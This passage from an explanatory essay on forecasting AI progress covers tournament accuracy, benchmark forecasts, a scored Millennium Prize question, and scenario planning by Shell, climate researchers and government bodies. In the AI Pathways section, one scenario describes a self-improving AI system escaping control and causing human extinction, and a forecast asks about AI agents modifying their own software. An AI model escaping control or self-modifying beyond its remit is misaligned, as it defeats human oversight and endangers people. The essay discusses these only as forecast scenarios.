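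In the fourth year, Chang and colleagues asked trained forecasters to tick which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes (records of how often similar events had happened) were more accurate. Thinking about wildcards and rare shocks made no detectable difference to accuracy. But forecasters chose which boxes to tick, so the difference in accuracy may have arisen because comparison classes were easier to find for easier questions.

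### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether the forecasters' exact percentages added accuracy beyond a rough sense of what was likely. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, rounded each one to the middle of a wider category, and measured how much worse its score became. A seven-category scale corresponds roughly to the official vocabulary of US intelligence reports, from "remote" to "almost certain". A three-category scale corresponds to low, moderate and high confidence, and a two-category scale to phrases such as "we assess", which convey only that a statement is probably true.

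| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% (2.4%) | 18% (11%) | 49% (30%) |
| Superforecasters | 40% (10%) | 236% (55%) | 562% (142%) |
| Everyone | 1.9% (1.2%) | 12% (7.3%) | 31% (22%) |

The figures are the average loss of accuracy per question, with the median in brackets. Even the weakest forecasters lost some accuracy when the categories were coarse, and the best lost most. The superforecasters' percentage losses look large because their scores were close to perfect. Suppose one of them gives an event a 2% chance, and that is its true probability. With three categories, her forecast becomes 16.7%. On the halved Brier scale that Friedman and colleagues use, her expected score roughly doubles, from 0.020 to 0.041, which is still a good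 score.

How much precision helps therefore depends on how close a forecast is to 0% or 100%. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' answers to seven categories, the average loss was 86% for answers in the lowest and highest categories and under 2% for those near 50%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme answers slightly improved accuracy on the median question, presumably because many of them were overconfident. Mellers and colleagues also found that when forecasters said 100% early in a question's forecasting period, they were right only about 70% of the time.

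Rounding to three categories would turn both the 30% for "slow" and the 20% for "rapid" on the invented menu into 16.7%, so a reader could no longer tell which the menu's author thought more likely. But if her beliefs were correct, her expected score would worsen by only 3%. The same rounding would do far more damage to a 2% chance of catastrophe.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many probability categories each person could use before adding more stopped improving accuracy. The average superforecaster could use about 11, or steps of roughly nine percentage points. From their regressions, they estimated that a typical forecaster outside that group could use about four. The test is strict and underrates people who answered few questions. Still, it suggests that one person's 20% and 30% may not differ meaningfully unless she has a very good record, and it doesn't support distinguishing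 23% from 24%.

### Seventy-six days and four years

IARPA required every question to be precise enough for judges to record an outcome. A scenario like "moderate progress" isn't that precise, as the dispute over LEAP's panel vote showed.

The horizons differ even more. The questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none for more than 418. The forecasts that Friedman and colleagues rounded were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. The end of 2030 is about 20 times that far from December 2026. Precision helped at every horizon in their data, but they warn that the data can't describe forecasts made years ahead.

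Accuracy also depended heavily on how close the deadline was. On second-year questions open for at least a month, superforecasters' average score went from 0.25 in the first week to 0.07 in the last. The average for untrained people working alone went from 0.46 to 0.26. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would have scored 0.50, so about three months before the answer, the untrained forecasters did only slightly better than that.

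In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and several colleagues checked probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. So knowledge can improve forecasts over decades in some fields. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and AI changes quickly.

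People who publish short lists of AI scenarios also lack the feedback that tournament forecasters get. The Good Judgment Project scored 85 questions in the first year and 114 in the second, and forecasters could see how they were doing. Mellers and colleagues compare them to weather forecasters and expert bridge players, who are also well calibrated and learn quickly whether they were right. A person who publishes a list for 2030 gets one result, four years later, and may have changed her method several times by then.

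Most tournament questions had two possible outcomes, and Friedman and colleagues used only those. The tournaments therefore provide little evidence about how well people divide 100% among three or more scenarios, where the way the possibilities are grouped can change the answers. They support giving a number rather than a vague phrase, and training people to look for comparison classes, but they don't show that a 20% probability for "rapid" by 2030 is calibrated.

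### How forecasts of AI have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The extinction estimates in the previous section come from this tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the progress AI actually made.

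| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we read these figures as the chance of at least that much progress, a calibrated forecaster should see a result in her top 10% about one time in ten. Superforecasters saw such a result in three cases out of four. The four results aren't independent, since a general speed-up in AI would raise them all, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to several small ones. The experts did better, but they also gave each result less than a 50% chance.

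The forecasters overestimated progress in two climate technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove more than thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. Adjusting the forecasts on the assumption that experts underestimate new technology would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate ones worse.

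Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters couldn't beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

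Some good forecasters start from the trend. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains his estimate of the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. He judged that the share, 0.27% at the end of 2024, was doubling each year, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He then asked what could prove him wrong in either direction, such as a regulatory backlash after an accident. The median expert forecast was 7.3% for 2027 and 20% for 2030. Readers will be able to check both forecasts against the actual share.

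Other checks on AI forecasts have given similar results to the 2022 tournament. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, both AI experts and superforecasters systematically underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus community were the best calibrated. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

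The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel, LEAP, made a similar error. Its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

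The 2022 tournament doesn't help readers decide whose long-range views to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so picking the most accurate quarter of participants wouldn't favour either the worried or the unworried.

### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had earned the prize. In August and September 2025 LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answers of 277 experts were 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter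 gave one below 30%.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, and a computer can check every step. Two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

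That is not yet a "yes" to LEAP's question, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute considers a solution only after a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the institute called the proof historic but said that a computer's check was not enough and that mathematicians must also understand the proof.

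Suppose a journal publishes an explained version in 2027. The prize could follow in 2029 at the earliest. The wait after publication was more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar wait here would last past 2030. The people who expected AI to do it soonest would then get the worst scores on the 2030 question. Mayland, who gave it 40%, would score 0.32, while someone who said 10% would score 0.02.

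The rules also made a "yes" by 2027 nearly impossible, because it required a publication by the end of 2025, within about four months of the survey. Mayland noticed this and gave 2%. The median expert's 10% suggests that many respondents hadn't taken in the rules or were answering a looser question about when AI would find a proof. Some may also have been unwilling to answer near zero, since people tend to drift towards 50% on yes-or-no questions.

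Small differences in wording can matter even more. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires a peer-reviewed publication and an AI "operating independently", so a proof that Alpöge guided probably doesn't count. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. LEAP's "substantially assist" is broader. It applies if five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to have come about without the AI. The last condition is open to dispute, because nobody can test what would have happened in 2026 without Claude.

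If the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the proof before 2040, the median forecast of 60% for that year will score 0.32, where lower is better. The quarter of experts above 81% will score at most 0.07, and the quarter below 30% at least 0.98. That outcome is a little less than three times as likely under an 81% forecast as under a 30% one, but one outcome can't settle whether 60% was the right number. Mellers and colleagues give an example of a sound forecast that scored badly. In 2011 their best forecasters put about 20% on a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year, which matched how often such clashes had happened, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed. In December a fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams' average score on the question was 1.44, worse than that of untrained individuals.

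The date of the proof is more informative than the "yes". Many respondents seem to have been forecasting the proof itself, and their median forecast was only a 10% chance by the end of 2027. The proof came fourteen months after the survey. In the 2022 tournament, too, AI progress repeatedly fell within the top tenth of superforecasters' expectations.

Early results can also make well-calibrated forecasters look too cautious. A question like "Will this happen by 2040?" can close before 2040 only if the answer is yes. Even if a panel gave perfectly calibrated probabilities for a hundred such questions, every one that had closed by 2026 would have closed as a yes. The evidence from the Riemann proof has this bias, and so does any record benchmark score that arrives ahead of schedule. Most of the evidence from the 2022 tournament doesn't, because its benchmark questions came due whatever the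 answer.

The LEAP question has detailed rules, but it specifies an event, a date and a judge, which the scenarios in the same survey do not. Settling a problem that had been open since 1859 fits the rapid scenario's description of research. But that scenario also includes household robots that fix the plumbing, so we can't tell from one proof whether it has come true, or how much the 23% should change. People can argue about the dated question's rules, but each expert will eventually have a score. An author who wants to be accountable for her list of scenarios could publish a few such questions beside it, with a probability for each question under each scenario.

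### Scoring answers that nobody can check yet

Even dated questions about 2040 can't be scored until then. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring as a substitute. The organisers ask two separate groups of skilled forecasters the same questions and reward each person for how closely they predict the other group's median. The scores are ready as soon as both groups have answered.

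The method relies on what each forecaster expects of the other group. She doesn't know what its members will say, but she knows that they are capable and are trying to predict her group's answers in turn. If she thinks they will look at the same evidence and reason well, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth. That gives her a reason to work hard and answer honestly, even if nobody will know the outcome in her lifetime.

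Karger and his colleagues first tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers they could check soon. They randomly assigned people to normal scoring, reciprocal scoring or pay that didn't depend on accuracy. Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as normal scoring, and both did better than flat pay. In a second study, two teams of superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent. The first study is stronger evidence because it compared forecasts with real outcomes. But it can't show that the method works for questions decades away, for the same reason that the Good Judgment Project can't.

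The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it assumes the other group will be right. An AI researcher in 2022 might have thought that AI had a 40% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, while knowing that superforecasters were sceptical. Reciprocal scoring against them would have rewarded her most for answering about 2%, their own estimate. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, her 40% would have scored 0.72 when AI reached gold, and 2% would have scored 1.92. Reciprocal scoring rewards private knowledge only if a forecaster can expect the other group to have it too, and it reinforces mistakes that a whole group shares.

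Organisers can ask a participant for both her own belief and her prediction of the group's median, but they reward only the prediction, so her belief is again an unscored opinion. They also have to decide which group counts as skilled. In the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, the AI experts' final median probability of human extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. A participant could earn her reward for either figure, depending on whose median she had to predict, and the short-term results gave no grounds for preferring one group's answer.

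## Why do many scenario planners refuse to attach probabilities?

Scenario planners help companies and governments prepare for an uncertain future by writing a few stories about how the world could develop and asking how a strategy would fare in each. They often leave out probabilities on purpose, mainly because they worry that a manager who sees 50% beside one story will plan for that story and neglect the rest.

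### The Shell tradition

Much of this practice goes back to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the late 1960s Shell planned with a computer system that looked six years ahead and assumed a future much like the past. Pierre Wack and Ted Newland led the search for a better method. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that Shell's managers could not see what to do with an early set of four scenarios, which varied obvious uncertainties such as economic growth.

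Wack's team then studied the interests of each oil-producing country. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more from oil than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. The planners concluded that a major disruption was coming. In September 1972 they showed top managers two families of scenarios. In the first, oil supply ran short around 1975. They included the second, in which there was enough oil, to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. They called one version of it the "three-miracles" scenario, because it required vast new discoveries, producer countries willing to drain their reserves for their customers, and no wars or accidents. An oil embargo and a price shock followed in autumn 1973.

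Wack did use probabilities in this argument. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province. If the chances in three provinces were independent, the probability of success in all three would be only 0.30³ = 2.7%. Wack also described the disruption family as the most likely outcome, but he would not put a percentage on each scenario. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Wack thought managers relied too much on forecasts, and percentages would have made the scenarios look like more forecasts.

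Shell's planners asked only that a scenario be plausible. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of the practice by two former Shell staff, reports that managers who saw three scenarios tended to choose the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 Shell usually wrote two. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a summary of Wack's advice, adds that two scenarios can also fail, because managers split the difference between a good future and a bad one. Wack preferred three scenarios, two describing different worlds and one that continues the company's existing thinking and shows how fragile it is. The scenarios in the invented menu of slow, moderate and rapid progress differ only in speed, so by this advice the menu would mislead managers even without its percentages.

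Millett lists further reasons for leaving probabilities out. The least likely scenario can matter most. Numbers give a false impression of precision and distract from the story. Teams can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Some planners also object that probabilities adding up to 100% need a complete list of possible futures, which nobody can make decades ahead.

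Some planners have used probabilities. Ian Wilson at General Electric put rough probabilities on four scenarios for the American consumer market, though he stopped after he began working closely with Wack. Millett, who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with probabilities, doubts that managers treat unweighted scenarios equally. In his experience, they favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect wishful thinking and the company's culture. Asking for a probability makes them examine likely futures they dislike and explain their assumptions. He still recommends it only for teams that have the time and are comfortable with probabilities.

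### One decision in three futures

Decision analysts reply that anyone who chooses between plans already gives weights to the possible futures, so those weights should be open to inspection. Suppose a government must decide how much capacity to build for testing the AI systems that its hospitals and schools will use. It can wait, build in stages or build fully now. The table combines the invented menu's probabilities with invented costs, in millions of dollars through the end of 2030. The costs include damage from faulty systems, minus any savings. "Regret" is how much more an option costs than the cheapest option in the same future.

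| Option | Slow (30%) | Moderate (50%) | Rapid (20%) | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 200 | 50 | 160 |
| Build in stages | 40 | 50 | 80 | 53 | 40 |
| Build fully now | 90 | 90 | 40 | 80 | 90 |

Waiting has the lowest average cost. It is also the best choice in the "moderate" future, which is the one a reader would plan for if they looked only at the most likely scenario. But if progress is rapid, waiting is by far the worst choice. Building in stages is never the cheapest option, but its cost is always within $40 million of the cheapest. Wack's team used the same idea in 1973, when they wrote two "phantom" scenarios to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for an oil shock that came 5 or 15 years late.

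The choice depends on the probability of rapid progress. Call it r, and keep slow and moderate in their ratio of three to five. The average costs are then:

- wait: 12.5 + 187.5r
- build in stages: 46.25 + 33.75r
- build fully now: 90 − 50r

Waiting costs least on average if r is below 22%, building in stages if r is between 22% and 52%, and building fully if r is above 52%. The menu's 20% is only two points below the first threshold. In the earlier example of partition dependence, an author who believed 20% wrote 24% on a list of three, and that error alone would change the government's choice. At 14%, the average from the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, waiting would cost least.

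A minister who builds in stages acts as if rapid progress has more than a 22% chance, or as if avoiding a possible $200 million bill is worth a $3 million higher average cost. Either position can be reasonable, but without numbers nobody can tell which one applies or how much the caution costs. If rapid progress had a 5% chance, building in stages would cost $26 million more on average than waiting.

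Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret doesn't avoid weights either. Suppose someone adds a fourth story, in which AI runs out of control and the three options cost $1,000 million, $600 million and $200 million. The maximum regret of building in stages rises to $400 million, while that of building fully stays at $90 million, so building fully becomes the choice. This happens whether the new story's probability is one in ten or one in a million. A planner who assigns no probabilities still influences the decision by choosing which stories to include.

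Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, offer a way between the two positions. They start with the available policies, look for one that does fairly well across many futures, and then ask how probable the futures where it does badly would have to be to justify abandoning it. In a climate study they describe, the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the chances of drastic damage and of a highly variable climate. In the testing example, those threshold probabilities are 22% and 52%, so ministers who disagree about whether rapid progress has a 25% or a 45% chance can still agree to build in stages.

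Lempert and colleagues admit that this method is subjective too, since analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies to compare. They think the usual approach of estimating probabilities before comparing policies works better when scientists understand a problem well or when there are few ways to hedge.

### The quarrel over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have argued for 25 years about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The IPCC expressed no preference among them and gave none a probability.

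Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. He thought experts should give policymakers the odds, because policymakers have to decide which risks to guard against. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest". Nakicenovic had led the work on the IPCC's scenarios. In a later essay, Lempert and colleagues explained why emissions are harder to forecast than the climate's response to them. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which influence one another, and the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th.

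The IPCC attached no probabilities to its emission scenarios, but users soon did. In 2001 it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100, and within months other climate scientists had turned this into a 90% interval of 1.7 to 4.9 °C by treating the scenarios as equally likely. This made each storyline's probability depend on how many variants the modellers had written for it. A storyline of rapid economic growth had 17 of the 40 scenarios and so got 42.5%, while one of a divided world had six and got 15%.

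Ho, Budescu and Bosetti (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, note that other users simply pick a few scenarios. Ho and colleagues asked experts to compare emission levels in pairs and calculated probabilities from the answers. The experts disagreed widely but clearly did not consider the scenarios equally likely.

A later set of climate pathways caused a sharper dispute. Many studies of climate damage used the highest of them, RCP8.5, and called it "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because RCP8.5 described an unlikely, high-risk future in which coal use grew about fivefold by 2100. Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that emissions had so far followed RCP8.5 closely and that it remained useful for the years up to 2050. Both sides could be right, since they were mostly discussing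 different periods. But a reader of a damage estimate for 2100 could easily have taken "business as usual" to mean "most likely".

Researchers have since tried several ways to add probabilities. *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* estimates how likely each pathway is by comparing its implied emissions with the spread of emissions in economic models. Venmans and Carr (2022) weight climate scenarios to get a single distribution of future temperatures for financial stress tests. A bank needs such a distribution to calculate its value at risk, the loss it has only a small, stated chance of exceeding. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), in *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, derive probabilities for future climate policies partly from economists' estimates of the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does.

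This history supports Schneider on one point, because the IPCC's refusal to assign probabilities didn't keep them out of climate research and left the weighting to people who often used crude methods. The history doesn't show that official probabilities would have been accurate, and the wide disagreement among Ho's experts is a reason to doubt that they would have been.

### Does scenario planning improve decisions?

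Shell's foresight before 1973 is the most famous evidence for scenario planning, but its effect inside the company was modest. Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the company came close to closing its scenario unit at least three times. Shell's history also can't show how the company would have done without scenarios.

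Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey in which 65% of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011, and another of 77 large companies in which foresight work seemed to help firms notice change and learn. But managers' opinions of their own planning are weak evidence that it works, because these surveys did not randomly assign companies to plan with or without scenarios. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014) counts about 2,200 peer-reviewed articles a year on the subject in English.

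Few controlled experiments have tested scenario planning. In experiments Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, which is probably an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning made people less likely to change their choice when the same facts were presented as gains instead of losses. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested experts judging long-range investments. A single scenario raised or lowered an expert's opinion of an investment depending on how it fared in that scenario, while experts who had worked through several scenarios tended to favour more flexible options. These experiments measured opinions and preferences, and none tracked real decisions for years to see whether they turned out better.

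Tetlock's research gives mixed evidence on whether scenarios improve forecasts. Scenario training made the Good Judgment Project's volunteers about a tenth more accurate, but the better experts lost their advantage when they judged many detailed futures for Canada. Neither exercise tested the multi-year research that Shell did. In strategy+business, a Shell veteran complained that companies had reduced the method to a three- or four-day workshop, after which people return to business as usual.

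Leaving out probabilities doesn't stop people from fixing on one scenario. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper on military uses of AI, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that decision-makers often settle on one even when they have several. They cite the research organisation RAND's 1960 nuclear-war scenarios, 90% of which assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Planning for that unlikely event encouraged the government to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which raised the risk of an accidental launch. Montgomery and Nelson also criticise planning by probabilities, because people round small ones down to zero. Before September 2001, American agencies dismissed warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons because they thought such a plot highly unlikely.

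### Two sets of AI scenarios for governments

Like many scenario planners, the UK Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, put no probabilities on their AI scenarios. Both built their scenarios by combining uncertain factors and removing combinations that made little sense.

For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition uses the same approach with job losses as a sixth factor.

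| Trajectory to 2030 | What AI can do | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn; Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy |
| Progress takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

The office says that estimating likelihood is "outside the scope" of its work. It describes the five scenarios as "not mutually exclusive" because the real future will mix elements of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. In all five scenarios, the British government takes no new action, so that officials can use them to test policies. A probability for Take-Off would therefore be the chance of that future if Britain did nothing new, and it might change once officials acted.

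The three trajectories are closer to a partition, and a reader could reasonably put probabilities on them. The office comes close to doing so itself in its key findings, where it makes forecasts in words instead of numbers. It writes that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", that systems will "likely" become more autonomous by 2030, and that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI.

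*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, each with two endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. According to the Centre's account of its method, the team began with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them using comments from 20 experts.

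The team considered assigning likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it. The way the team chose its scenarios is another good reason not to assign likelihoods. It left out futures in which powerful open models (ones that anyone can download) exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. A list chosen this way is useful for testing policies, but readers would overestimate the chance of misuse if they assumed that the five stories were all that could happen.

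Like the British office, the team still judges likelihood. It had to decide which combinations were implausible, and one of CFG's main takeaways is that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Since none of the five scenarios has a probability, readers can't tell how unlikely CFG thinks non-disruptive scenarios are, or whether they include Plateau, the least dramatic of the five.

### Questions that show which future is coming

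In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with forecasting. They argue that scenarios give too broad a view of the future to guide a decision, while a single forecast gives too narrow a view. They would keep the scenarios and attach to each a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would indicate which future is approaching. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification.

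Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. For Triumphant China, they suggest asking whether China will control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network will have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America. Forecasters' probabilities give a warning before the events happen. If the estimated chance that China will seize Itu Aba rises from 10% to 20%, the US Navy learns something useful. If forecasts for the whole cluster of questions rise together, the government may want to rethink its strategy.

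The method addresses some known weaknesses of scenarios. Precise questions prevent later arguments about what counts as, say, a large troop movement. Varied questions keep analysts from reading too much into one event, and questions that could count against a scenario make it harder to see only supporting evidence. The short horizon also matters, because Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing three to five years ahead.

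The difficult part is connecting the short-term answers to the distant scenario. The answer to each of the first two China questions was "no", since China did not take Itu Aba and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023. But both answers would probably have been "no" even if China were on its way to dominance in 2050, so they are little evidence for or against the scenario. A question is useful if its answer would be much more likely in one future than in another.

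Suppose the invented menu's author asks whether AI will reliably complete month-long software projects by the end of 2027. She thinks the chance of a "yes" is 10% if progress to 2030 is slow, 40% if moderate and 80% if rapid. Multiplying these by her scenario probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20% gives 3%, 20% and 16%, a total of 39%. If the answer is "yes", her probability of rapid progress rises to 16/39, or 41%. If it is "no", it falls to 4/61, or about 7%. In the testing example, a "yes" would take that probability past the 22% threshold for building in stages.

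She could not have calculated the 41% without her starting 20%. A planner who refuses to weight the scenarios could say only that a "yes" is eight times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The method also relies on her estimates of the chance of a "yes" in each scenario (10%, 40% and 80%), which nobody can score, since only one of the three futures will happen.

The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios show why a cluster needs variety. In Plateau, developers train the largest public models with well over 10²⁷ computing operations by mid-2026, but progress has largely stalled by the end of that year. An analyst who tracked only computing could easily mistake this future for a faster one. The Centre notes that training runs can be about as large in gradual scenarios as in the others, because capability also depends on factors such as the quality of training methods. A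 question about what AI can do would be more informative. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which gave no sign of a plateau.

### The AI Pathways workshop

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, tried something similar in a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. They began with four scenarios for 2030:

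- In "The Pause Perdures", society agrees to stop at systems not much more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international organisation controls a single superintelligent system and prevents rivals.
- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", people benefit from many competing AI systems and hand over more and more decisions, until things go wrong in ways that few understand.
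- In "Crash on Takeoff", a system that improves itself escapes control and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Experts listed developments that could push the world towards each scenario. The organisers ranked these and turned the most important into about twenty topics for forecasting questions. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part, with five or six answering each question on average. Many questions were about the effect of a policy. For example, the median forecast was a 90% chance that AI agents would improve their own software if governments did not restrict the agents' access to the underlying models, and 67% if they did.

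The published results cover policies, companies and risks, but they don't give a probability for any of the four scenarios. They do imply an upper limit for "Crash on Takeoff", which involves human extinction by 2030. The median forecast was a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by that year, so forecasters with that view should give the scenario at most 2%. Someone who saw only the list of four might have guessed 25% for it.

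Some of the short-term forecasts can now be checked. Participants gave a 45% chance that open models would match GPT-4 by 2027, and open models passed it well before then. They gave a 15% chance that governments would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. A US executive order introduced such a requirement in October 2023, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AI systems are now far more capable than GPT-4, so "The Pause Perdures" could come true only if governments or companies withdrew them. Events so far are much closer to "Accelerando, Diminuendo", in which competing companies offer many useful systems by 2025 and people delegate more decisions to them in 2026. But the same early events would also fit a future in which nothing goes badly wrong, and the workshop had no scenario for that.

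## Do conditional forecasts and conditional trees do better?

Forecasters can keep the list of scenarios and forecast what would follow if each one happened, instead of assigning each a probability. These conditional forecasts don't have to add up to 100% across scenarios, and leaving a future off the list doesn't distort the forecasts for the scenarios on it.

### The menu as a set of suppositions

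Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how dangerous AI would be if progress to 2030 were slow and if it were rapid. One question was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers, with two related forecasts.

| Median expert forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
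|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute described the difference as a roughly fivefold increase in the risk of catastrophe. That is about right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than 12 times as high under rapid progress. The added risk still grows with time, from about 0.9 percentage points by 2030 to 8 points by 2100.

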